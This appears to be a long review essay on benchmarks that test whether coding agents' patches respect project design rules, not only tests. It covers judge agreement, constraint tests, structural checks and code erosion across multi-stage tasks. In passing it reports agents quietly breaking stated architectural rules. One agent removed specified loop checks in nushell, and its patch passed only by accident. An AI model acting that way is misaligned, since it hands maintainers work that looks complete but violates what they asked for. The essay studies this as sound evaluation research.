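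κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

With p = 0.808, a kappa of 0.7934 requires c to be about 0.07, which is impossible with three labels. Suppose both sides agreed on "satisfied" in a share a₁ of cases, "violated" in a₂ and "neutral" in a₃. These shares add up to 0.808. Each side used each label at least that often, so c is at least a₁² + a₂² + a₃². This sum is smallest when the shares are equal, at 0.808²/3 = 0.218. Kappa can therefore be no higher than 0.755, and would be about 0.70 if the labels were as common as in the table above. One of the figures may be wrong, or the 0.7934 may describe something else, such as agreement between the two developers.

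At least two of the three judges gave the same verdict in 95.25% of cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because three judges who each picked one of three labels at random would do so in 78% of cases.

A kappa near 0.7 is in line with other recent checks. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), which grades whole projects written by agents, a language model's verdicts on explicit requirements matched those of human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), two strong models graded the same answers against written criteria and reached a kappa of 0.746. *SWE Atlas* attributes this agreement to criteria that each cover one point and make sense on their own. When a single model graded the same answers five times, its kappa with itself was 0.983, so a judge can be very consistent and still disagree with another judge in a fair number of cases.

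The human labels are uncertain too. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of patches at Google reported a kappa of 0.75, but only for the 70.4% of patches on which the human raters were unanimous. Disputed patches are probably the hardest to judge, and raters often disagree about design.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it has to check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed closely with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but did worse when they had to follow an agent's actions through a long log and decide whether the outcome met the instructions. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that verdicts on code also depend on the model, task format and prompt wording. These weaknesses matter more when developers use a judge's verdict as a training reward.

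SWE-Shield's scoring magnifies the judges' errors. If the judges wrongly reported a violation for 5% of the rules that patches follow, a patch that followed all three of its applicable rules would still have a 14% chance of being counted as a violation.

Yu and colleagues don't give a score for the reference patches, which would show how much of the violation rate comes from mistaken verdicts or doubtful rules. They do report that some developer-approved fixes also failed to follow all the relevant constraints. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the reference patches, so it would be unwise to assume that merged code scores 100%.

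### A Django rule that the issue contradicts

One of the paper's examples of a violation is a patch for Django's file locks, which stop two processes from using the same file at once. In September 2020, jamercee (2020) reported in *Bug in posix implementation of django/core/files/locks.py* that `lock()` always returned `False`, even when it had obtained the lock. The function compared the result of a system call with 0, but that call returns `None` when it succeeds and raises an `OSError` when it fails.

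The maintainers' fix, merged as pull request #13410, returns `True` if the call succeeds and `False` if it raises a `BlockingIOError`. Python raises this type of `OSError` when another process already holds the lock. The agent's patch catches every `OSError`.

Suppose the call fails for another reason, such as the file system not supporting locks. With the merged fix, the error reaches the calling code and a developer can see what went wrong. The agent's version returns `False`, so the program behaves as if another process held the lock, and might wait for it forever. A test where one process tries to take a lock that another holds would pass with either version.

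Yu and colleagues present this as project knowledge that agents consistently miss. But jamercee's report, which is also the task description, includes a suggested patch that catches `OSError`. *code agent trajectory*, a sample agent run on this issue, shows what can follow. The agent copied the suggestion and noted that its change matched the proposed fix exactly. (The run has the same file name as a sample that DeepSeek published with its V3.1 model, and is probably a copy of it.)

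The agent also had no way to look the rule up, because it receives a version of the repository from before the review that set the rule. A Django maintainer later explained that he and others had discussed the options during that review and decided to catch only `BlockingIOError` (Dailloux, *Django cron file lock breaks with django 3.2*).

The maintainers' choice also caused problems. Before the fix, `lock()` let the error through when another process held the lock, and the scheduling tool django-cron relied on that error to avoid starting a job twice. Dailloux found that after the upgrade his jobs ran several times at once and used up the database's connections. The maintainers answered that `lock()` was a private function and that the release notes had announced the change. In May 2026 the developers of Review Board, a code-review tool, discovered that their own lock had not worked since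 the same release (*Fix locking in the extension manager*, 2026). The version that catches every `OSError` would have broken both tools in the same way. Catching only `BlockingIOError` is the better design because it doesn't hide unrelated errors, but that was the maintainers' judgement, and a competent newcomer could have missed it.

Another example in the paper is closer to an ordinary bug. A Django query returned duplicate rows, and Live-SWE-agent removed them with `distinct()`. The patch passed all the tests, but Django's developers had once merged the same fix and later reverted it because it failed on PostgreSQL. A test that ran on PostgreSQL could have caught this. Some of the violations SWE-Shield counts are thus errors in situations that the tests don't cover, so its violation rate measures more than how code is structured.

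### Giving agents the rules

Yu and colleagues tested whether agents violated design constraints because they didn't know them. They gave the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their first patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate had the largest drop, falling by about a sixth, from 37.15% to 30.80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 39.92% to 35.27%.

In one of the remaining cases, the rule required the agent to reuse existing functions for finding a minimum and maximum. The revised patch referred to those functions but didn't use them as the main method, and in some situations it still ran its own copy of the logic. The agent had both the rule and the functions available, so a lack of information can't explain the duplication.

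The small improvement is harder to interpret. Some of the remaining violations will be errors by the judges, which revising a patch cannot fix. Also, no comparison group revised its patches without seeing the rules, so part of the gain may come from revising at all rather than from the rules themselves.

Revising also broke working code. Pass rates fell for every model except GPT-5, which improved slightly. Goel and colleagues saw similar losses when they trimmed finished patches.

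### SWE-Gate's constraint tests

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids unreliable judges by turning each rule into a test. It also starts from review comments, but keeps only requests that a program can check and that go beyond fixing the bug. In one example, a contributor to the data-validation library Pydantic added a feature by changing a public data format. A reviewer objected that this would break other people's code and proposed a new optional parameter instead. One test can check that the feature works, and another that code written for the old format still runs.

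The benchmark doesn't use the original bug. An AI agent looks for a suitable place in a different project, injects a bug there, and writes two tests and two repairs. He and colleagues accept the task only if the results follow this pattern:

| State of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | passes | – |
| With the injected bug | fails | – |
| With a repair that breaks the rule | passes | fails |
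| With a repair that follows the rule | passes | passes |

A repair can fix the bug without satisfying the rule (third row), or it can do both (last row). In one task, a program that exports tables should raise an error for data types it can't write, and the rule requires the error message to name the type. A repair that raises an error with a vague message passes the functional test but fails the constraint test.

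A language model then screened out artificial or inconsistent tasks, and the researchers inspected the rest. The finished benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects.

He and colleagues ran four models on every task, once with the rule in the prompt and once without it, using the same hidden tests both times. The counts for the runs without the rule can be calculated from the percentages in the paper.

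| Model | Repairs that pass, rule shown | Of these, break the rule | Repairs that pass, rule not shown | Of these, break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) | 229 | 104 (45.4%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) | 217 | 107 (49.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) | 212 | 97 (45.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 48 | 38 (79.2%) |
| All four | 644 | 221 (34.3%) | 706 | 346 (49.0%) |

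The paper's headline result, 221 of 644, comes from runs in which the agents were given the rule, so it measures how often they fail to follow an explicit instruction. When agents were not given the rule, about half of the passing repairs broke it.

Showing the rule raised the number of repairs that passed both tests from 360 to 423, but the number that passed the functional tests fell from 706 to 644. GPT-5.5 lost only two passing repairs, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 30. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement makes the repair more complicated and may steer an agent away from a simpler fix. This is some evidence of a trade-off between following design rules and passing functional tests, though mainly for the weaker models. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

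The agents did worst on rules that require looking past the reported failure. When shown the rules, GPT-5.5 followed 63% of those requiring a general fix and 82% of those requiring the code to distinguish a missing value from an empty one. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini were 46% and 74%. The categories overlap, and some are small.

### What each method can measure

A constraint test gives the same result every time, and anyone can check that result by reading the test and rerunning it. But the test can only check what a program does. Half of SWE-Gate's tasks involve rules about errors, and nearly half involve data formats and types. The category for general fixes would cover the eight-character special case for dates, which would ordinarily be called a functional bug.

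The copy patch would be harder to include. A test could catch it by calling `parse_date` directly with "2026-3-7", but SWE-Gate's screening rejects rules that prescribe a particular function or way of building the repair, and "correct the shared helper" is such a rule. The screening protects agents from arbitrary demands like the `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench Verified, but it also excludes much of what maintainers mean by design. For METR's grapheme function, a test of behaviour couldn't distinguish the two versions because they behaved identically.

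A judge can recognise from the code that an agent has duplicated an existing function. It can also accept a good solution that nobody foresaw, which a fixed test may reject. However, it has a substantial error rate on the very questions that need a judge. Structural checks, which examine how code is organised, avoid some of this trade-off when someone can state the rule precisely enough.

The benchmarks also differ in how realistic their tasks are. SWE-Shield uses real issues and rules from the same projects, but agents may have memorized the merged fixes during training. SWE-Gate's new bugs reduce that risk, but its rules come from other projects, so the maintainers of the repaired code may never have asked for them.

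Neither benchmark measures how often ordinary passing patches break their projects' rules. He and colleagues chose tasks in which a natural repair fixes the bug but breaks the rule, which makes violations more likely than on a random issue. SWE-Shield's rules come from points that reviewers raised, often because a human contributor had first done something else. Both results are above a third partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks and rules.

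### Whether an unknown rule is a fair demand

Human contributors also break unwritten rules, but they learn those rules from review comments, which these agents never received. A low score can mean that the agent designs code badly, or only that nobody had told it the project's rules.

It is fair to expect an agent to follow rules it can find. If every other page of the accounting program calls `parse_date`, an agent that reads a few of them can work out the convention. Other rules, like the decision about `BlockingIOError`, don't exist yet when the agent starts. SWE-Shield's first way of linking rules to issues deliberately takes rules from the review of the fix itself, so it will include many that the agent could not have found, except where the same rule also appeared earlier. Scoring these separately from the rules the agent could have found would make the violation rate much easier to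 interpret.

SWE-Gate comes closer to separating these causes because it tested agents with and without the rule. Telling agents the rule reduced the share of passing repairs that broke it from 49% to 34%. Missing information therefore explains some of the violations, but most remained when agents had the rule in writing.

Fairness to the agent matters less for the question of what tests select for. A patch that hides unrelated errors has the same effect on Django, and gets full credit under a test-based reward, whether or not the agent could have known better. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out that when a team keeps such a rule only in conversation, nothing in the repository will reject the same mistake next time. After settling the matter, the Django maintainers could have written a test that makes the lock call fail for some other reason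 and checks that the error reaches the caller. An agent that copied the user's suggestion would have failed that test.

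## Architectural shortcuts in repositories built to detect them

In the accounting program, a structural check could search for code that parses dates outside `parse_date`. It would flag the copy patch without running it and give the same result every time, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as bad structure.

### Needle in the Repo

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 21 small C++ repositories. Each repository comes with an ordinary request that an agent can meet either by following the existing design or by taking a tempting shortcut that works just as well today. An agent solves a case only if its edit passes both hidden functional tests and a structural check written to detect the shortcut in that repository. The task description contains no advice on maintainability, so the agent has to infer the design from the code.

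Each case mainly concerns one of nine aspects of design. The last column gives the share of attempts that solved the cases.

| Aspect | What a well-designed edit does | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change locality | Keeps a change in one place | 3 | 48% |
| Reuse and awareness of the repository | Uses existing code instead of adding a parallel version | 3 | 32% |
| Division of responsibilities | Leaves each module to do its own job | 2 | 15% |
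| Extension structure | Adds behaviour without patching central logic | 2 | 41% |
| Interfaces and substitutability | Keeps interfaces narrow and avoids special treatment of subtypes | 2 | 26% |
| Dependency control | Adds no unnecessary links between modules | 2 | 4% |
| Testability and determinism | Keeps clocks and random numbers out of core logic | 3 | 45% |
| State ownership and lifecycle | Changes state only in the module that owns it | 2 | 59% |
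| Side-effect isolation | Keeps logging and tracing out of decisions | 2 | 48% |

One of the change-locality cases asks for a function, `add`, that works on four types of value. A C++ function declares the types of its inputs, so a developer can either write a separate version for each type, called an overload, or write one template from which the compiler generates the versions it needs. With two types chosen for illustration, the overloads would be

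```cpp
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
```

and the template would be

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

The request arrives in three steps. The main program calls `add` with all four types from the start, but at first the tests check only integers. By the third step, 17 of the 23 systems tested had written duplicate versions of `add` for different types, and their code still passed every functional test. The structural check looks for a generic definition and reports `ERR_DUPLICATED_IMPLEMENTATION` if it finds several explicit overloads instead.

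Another case closely resembles the copy patch. The repository already has code that parses and validates filters, and the agent has to make a new entry point use it. The shortcut is to write a second parser. To detect this, the structural check searches outside the approved files for `std::stoi`, which converts text to a number, and `std::isdigit`, which tests whether a character is a digit. It also looks for repeated validation and error handling. A parser that compared characters by hand might escape the search for those two functions. None of the 23 systems solved the case.

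### What the 64 structural failures show

Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, once on each of 21 cases. On average, the configurations solved 36.2% of the cases. The best two, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in agent mode, each solved 12 (57.1%). Configurations in agent mode averaged 45.0%, against 28.2% for models called directly. In agent mode, a model could browse the repository but not compile or run anything, which ordinary software agents routinely do.

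There were 483 outcomes in all, and 42 of them did not build. The published percentages give the counts for the others.

| | Passed the structural check | Failed the structural check |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 175 | 64 |
| Failed the functional tests | 152 | 50 |

Of the 239 outcomes that passed the functional tests, 64 (27%) failed the structural check, compared with 50 (25%) of the 202 that built but failed the tests. Passing the tests therefore had almost no association with good structure, much as in SWE-Shield. However, this comparison pools different cases, and an unfinished edit may avoid a forbidden pattern because it contains less code.

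The 27% also depends heavily on three cases. The `add` function accounts for 17 of the 64 failures, and a case about refactoring code for reuse accounts for 16. Another 15 come from a case in which one module hands a packet of data to the next, and the agents put the receiving module's validation in the handover function. In these three cases, 48 of 60 test-passing outcomes (80%) failed the structural check, compared with 16 of 179 (9%) in the other 18 cases. So most of the shortcuts that Zhu and colleagues anticipated rarely appeared in code that passed the tests.

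These counts come from the paper's text, but its table of individual cases doesn't match them. The structural failures in that table add up to only 32, which would lower the 27% to about 15%. The total of 64 appears in the abstract, the text and on the project's website, so it is probably the intended one.

The very low score for dependency control, where only two of 46 attempts succeeded, mostly reflects code that didn't work or didn't compile. According to the case counts in the text, at most ten of the 44 failures could have passed the functional tests. Dividing responsibilities, where 15.2% of attempts succeeded, is a better example of design faults that tests miss, since at least 15 of the 39 failures there passed the tests.

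Zhu and colleagues present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool. The 27% should not be taken as a rate for everyday work, because they chose situations in which a shortcut passes the tests and included only two cases for most aspects of design.

### Three patches to real projects

Larger projects contain shortcuts that nobody planted. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the *SWE-Milestone* benchmark from the release histories of seven open-source projects, and they show three agent patches beside the human versions.

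The first is for Apache Dubbo, a Java framework for calls between services. Dubbo resolves a call's arguments through a chain of resolvers. A resolver's `accept()` function determines whether it handles a parameter, and its `resolveValue()` function supplies the value. The task was to stop the last resolver in the chain from decoding stream parameters. The human developers put the new condition in `resolveValue()`, so the resolver still accepts the parameter and the framework can supply the real stream afterwards. The agent put the same condition in `accept()`, so the last resolver rejected the parameter, leaving nothing to handle it.

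This logic is at the wrong level of abstraction, but the patch also broke three pass-to-pass tests, so its test-based reward would have been zero. Existing tests can select against a misplaced responsibility when other code depends on it being in the right place.

The other two patches are for nushell, a command-line shell. One task required an error when a user writes `break` outside a loop. The human fix makes the function that compiles `break` check for a loop and return the error, with an exception for one known false alarm. The agent instead suppressed the error in every block of code, removed the checks and deleted `is_in_loop()`, the function that checks whether the compiler is inside a loop. The tests passed only because another function happened to have a fallback that catches the mistake. Deng and colleagues note that the agent removed behaviour that the written requirements specified,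 so a more thorough test could have failed this patch.

The last example involves the internal format of an error message in nushell. When a command's output has the wrong type, nushell creates an error with a field for the expected type. The human version keeps that field as a structured value, which other code can inspect. The agent's version turned it into plain text, so any code that needs the expected type would have to parse a sentence. The agent also left 35 lines of duplicate logic and some obsolete workarounds in place. Both versions pass the fail-to-pass tests. The agent's patch is smaller, changing two files where the human developers changed seven, but its design is worse.

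Deng and colleagues chose these patches to illustrate patterns, so the patches don't show how often agents write such code. *SWE Atlas* comes closer to measuring a rate for refactoring tasks, in which the agent has to improve code without changing what it does. Every model tested would pass 60 to 80% of these tasks if only the tests counted, but scores are much lower when graders add written criteria for maintainability and for cleaning up leftovers. The drop is likely to be larger than it would be for bug fixes, because the purpose of refactoring is to improve the code's structure.

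### Constraint Decay

None of the agents in Needle in the Repo knew in advance which structure the graders were looking for. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, put the structure in the prompt and measured how much harder it made the task. In 80 of their 100 tasks, the agent starts from an empty repository and writes the server for a site where users publish articles. Every prompt names one of eight web frameworks and then adds up to three requirements:

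- a layered architecture, with code for web requests, business logic, data access and data models in separate directories, and each layer depending only on the one below it
- a particular database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL
- an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program treat database records as ordinary objects.

The tests are identical throughout. They send 32 requests to the server and make 291 checks on its responses, and the score is the share of checks that succeed. Structural checks then test whether the agent followed the requirements, and code that fails one scores zero. The check for the layered architecture assigns files to layers by directory name and reads their import statements. It rejects code that has fewer than three of the four layers, or in which a lower layer imports from a higher one.

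The table gives the average scores of the eight configurations that did reasonably well without extra requirements. An asterisk marks those that Dente and colleagues ran on only 16 tasks to save money.

| Agent and model | No extra requirement | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5* | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5* | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 |
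| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5* | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2* | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 51.7 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 23.7 |

Scores fall by 30 points on average from the first column to the last. They still fall by 28 without the zeros given for breaking the required structure, so the servers themselves worked less well.

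Most of that fall has little to do with design quality. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points and requiring SQLite by 14.3, while the two ORMs each lowered them by 1.5 points or less. An agent that is free to choose can keep its data in memory and write no database queries, so requiring a database gives it more to get wrong. Requiring a layered architecture, the constraint that bears on how code is organised, lowered scores by 9.1 points.

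For the other 20 tasks, Dente and colleagues deleted a feature from an existing server with layers, a database and an ORM. GPT-5.2 completely restored the feature in 50 to 55% of tasks, and the other three models did so in 13 to 48%. These tasks have no version without that structure, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty it caused.

A rule about structure can make a feature harder to build. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build a task-management program whose services were not allowed to call each other. When a user comments on a task, the program has to notify the person assigned to it. The comment service doesn't have that person's identity, and the rule forbids it to call the task service to get it. In the best solutions, the router, which receives the user's request, passed the missing information along, but some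 agents quietly broke the rule.

### What the cost of structure implies for a test-only reward

The nine-point drop is some of the most direct evidence so far for the case in which quality makes passing less likely. Suppose an agent writes layered code half the time, and its servers pass 51% of the checks with layers and 60% without. If the reward is the share of checks passed, the average reward J is 0.555. By the rule for one training step, the logit for layered code changes by 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.555), or about −0.02, and the logit for unlayered code rises by the same amount. The ratio of layered to unlayered code falls from 1 to about 0.96. Unlike the drift between the helper patch and the copy patch, this shift doesn't depend on which design was more common at the start.

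In Constraint Decay, at most 0.7% of the runs that had structural requirements and passed the tests broke any of those requirements, so the agents showed no sign of having learned to ignore them. In SWE-Gate, a third of the passing repairs broke a rule that the agent had been shown. The requirements in Constraint Decay are probably easier to follow, since an agent can set up the directories and choose the libraries at the beginning. The 0.7% is also far below the 27% in Needle in the Repo, where the prompt doesn't state the structure, which suggests that agents can often produce the required structure when the prompt states it.

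Training based only on test results could gradually remove this habit, but Dente and colleagues didn't train any models, so their work doesn't show whether this happens in practice.

Scores may also have dropped because these agents lack skill that better agents will have. For the configurations marked with an asterisk, the first added requirement was always the layered architecture. MiniMax-M2.5 scored slightly higher with it, while Kimi-K2.5 lost about 14 points and GPT-5.2 lost 29. These differences are noisy because there were only four tasks at each level, but they don't suggest that layers inevitably make a server less reliable. The study included no Claude or Gemini models.

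More structure seems to have given the agents more places to make ordinary mistakes. Dente and colleagues classified the 194 failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent. In 71%, the server started and then behaved incorrectly, most often because of faulty database queries, database errors or mishandled logins. Agents also read about three times as much text per run with all three requirements as with none, which fits the idea that structure takes effort. But running out of steps was not the main reason they did worse, as only 3% of the failed runs had got stuck in a loop.

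### Whether structural checks encode their authors' taste

A structural check can only recognise the designs its author had in mind, so it may reject a sound alternative, as the `get_annotation` test did in SWE-bench Verified. The check on the `add` function could fairly be criticised for this. Four one-line overloads are easy to read, and the C++ standard library provides `std::to_string` as a set of overloads. A maintainer might prefer the template and still merge the overloads. Without the `add` case, the share of test-passing outcomes with a structural failure would fall from 27% to 22%.

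Another of Zhu and colleagues' checks depends partly on names. The task is to give a sorting stage a narrow view of some data instead of the whole buffer, and the check looks for a type with a name such as `SortView` or `IHitSorting`. Zhu and colleagues defend this by noting that the repository's existing types already follow this pattern. An agent that added a narrow view under an unexpected name could still fail. However, the six configurations that passed the tests but failed this check had added no view type at all, so naming did not cause their failures.

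Before using the checks, Zhu and colleagues tried them on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses, and revised them until they separated the good designs from the bad ones. This guards against careless errors, but the checks could still reject a good design that nobody on the team thought of. Running them on edits by experienced C++ developers who hadn't seen the checks would give a better estimate of how many sound solutions they reject.

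In Canedo's results, automated checks for broken structural rules and an LLM judge's scores for following those rules had a correlation of only 0.21. Canedo concludes that the two methods catch different violations and should be used together. The correlation may also be low because agents rarely break the rules, which leaves little variation for either method to measure.

The objection is much weaker when the project has stated the rule. *ContextCov* (2026) turns the instruction files that projects write for agents into automatic checks. The editor VS Code, for example, has a layered architecture in which a general utility for file paths belongs in the lowest layer. A program can detect a file in the wrong directory, a forbidden import or a circular dependency without a judgment about good style. Other rules, such as one that forbids a component from using another's storage keys, depend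 on what the code is for. *ContextCov* uses an LLM judge to check these, and violations it finds produce warnings but don't block the change.

General-purpose tools are a poor substitute for checks written for a particular project. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), nine free analysis tools with default settings together found only 8 of 31 planted defects. When agents received the exact locations of the defects from a commercial checker, the share they repaired rose by 43 to 48 percentage points, so missing information explains part of the problem here too. Agents that reviewed a defect-free change usually edited the code anyway.

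Planted shortcuts also can't show how much damage agents do in ordinary projects. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in the number of architectural smells (recognised signs of poor structure) in Java projects that adopted agents.

A more convincing test of a structural check is whether the code it rejects causes trouble later. The `add` case is a small example, because its three steps required agents to build on their own earlier edits. By the last step, 17 systems had the duplication that the check forbids, but the duplication had not yet stopped any of them from passing the tests.

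## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

The duplicate versions of `add` caused no trouble within three steps, and the copy patch for the date bug would cause none until somebody wanted dates with slashes. Testing a single patch can't reveal problems that arise only when somebody changes the code again. In 2026, two research groups built benchmarks in which agents keep extending their own code, so that bad structure can show up in later test results.

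### Thirty-six programs written in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts from an empty directory. At every later checkpoint it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out what it did before from the code alone.

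In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source files. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific code into every part of the first version will have a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints, while one that keeps that code in a single module can add another module for each new language.

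The specifications describe only the program's commands and outputs, which leaves the agent to choose the files, functions and data structures. It never sees the tests. Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates:

- A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes all of its tests and all those of earlier checkpoints.
- It counts as solved in isolation if the program passes all the new tests.
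- It counts as core-solved if the program passes the tests for behaviour that the specification explicitly mentions or shows.

The remaining tests cover error handling and edge cases, some of which the agent has to infer. The strict rate may therefore include some unfair failures, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

### How to calculate erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues expected agents to keep adding logic to functions that were already complicated. They call the result structural erosion, and measure it with cyclomatic complexity (CC), the count of separate paths through code. Every function f has a mass of

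mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where SLOC is its number of source lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose the accounting program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and four 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20. Only the large one is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/280, or 0.71.

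Developers and agents can easily lower this number without improving the program. If a developer splits the large function into three functions with complexities of 7, 7 and 8, erosion drops to zero, even if the pieces make no sense on their own. If an agent makes an unnecessary copy of one of the small functions, erosion drops to 200/300, or 0.67, so by this measure the copy patch would slightly improve the code.

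Duplication instead counts towards verbosity, the share of a program's lines that either duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 1,000-line program has 200 lines that match a pattern and 150 duplicated lines, with 50 lines in both groups, its verbosity is (200 + 150 − 50)/1,000 = 0.30. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public results page, gives the example of `a < b and b < c`, which can be shortened to `a < b < c` in Python. Orlanski and colleagues took the patterns from agents' code, advice on good practice and common complaints on social media. Many of them are more about taste than about how easy the program is to change.

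PyPI's *scb-check*, a command-line tool from the same project, calculates both measures for any codebase. Outside Python, its verbosity score includes only duplicated lines.

### Results for 15 models

No model completely solved any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict solve rate, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). It solved 55 (28.1%) in isolation, so at 26 checkpoints the new feature passed its tests but something from an earlier checkpoint didn't work. The 29 strict successes come from 18 problems, an average of 1.6 checkpoints in each.

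As the programs grew, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell across the models from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. These trends alone don't show that bad structure was the cause, because later checkpoints can also set harder tasks. Searching code by its structure, for example, is harder than searching for text, whatever program the agent starts from. Orlanski and colleagues had no comparison group that started the later checkpoints from well-designed code.

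The structure got worse by the paper's measures. Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program went from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns increased by only 0.3%.

In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line `main()` function that used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had replaced the library with its own loop. The loop handles seven options, each with one branch for the form `--role admin` and another for `--role=admin`. The 14 branches follow the same template, but the agent never wrote a shared helper for them. By then, `main()` had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92, which made its mass about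 18 times as large.

### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the repositories, a ratio of 2.0. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' programs and 0.19 in the repositories, a ratio of 2.3. The repositories' averages varied little with popularity.

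These differences are large, but the two groups wrote different software. The agents wrote small new programs that mostly read commands or requests and dispatch them, and long chains of branches accumulate in that kind of code. The repositories are finished projects of every kind. A fairer comparison would have people write the same 36 programs under the same conditions.

The comparison of trends is even weaker. Erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint in the agents' programs and by 0.005 per sampled commit in the human repositories, but a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, which many commits don't do. Verbosity also rose in 68% of the human repositories with enough history to measure, not far below the agents' 75.5%. The contrast is clearer for erosion, which rose in 53% of the human repositories.

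A project can score high without being neglected. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Scikit-learn, whose maintainers reviewed patches for METR, has a very low verbosity of 0.09 but an erosion of 0.41, above the human average.

### Whether better models write better-structured code

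GPT-5.5 had the highest strict solve rate of the 15 models, and also the lowest erosion (0.49) and verbosity (0.32). This is some evidence against the idea that agents get better at passing tests by sacrificing structure. However, the other models' results don't support the idea that more capable models generally write better-structured code.

| Model | Strictly solved | Core-solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
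|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.1% | 53.1% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same core solve rate as GPT-5.5 but much higher erosion. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the strict solve rate and erosion is −0.47, so models that solved more tended to write less eroded code. This association depends on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, two closely related OpenAI models, and without them the correlation is +0.10. Their lower erosion may come from something OpenAI did that is unrelated to their ability to pass tests.

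Snorkel AI has since published results for newer models, some of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Effort | Cost per checkpoint | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | $1.33 | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | $3.87 | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | $0.99 | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | $4.17 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
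| GPT-6 Sol | medium | $1.25 | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | extra high | $2.64 | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | $7.91 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The highest number of checkpoints strictly solved has risen by only three since GPT-5.5. Models that solve the same number of checkpoints still differ widely in the structure of their code. At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same strict solve rate, but erosion is 0.75 in GPT-6 Sol's programs and 0.47 in Claude Fable 5.1's.

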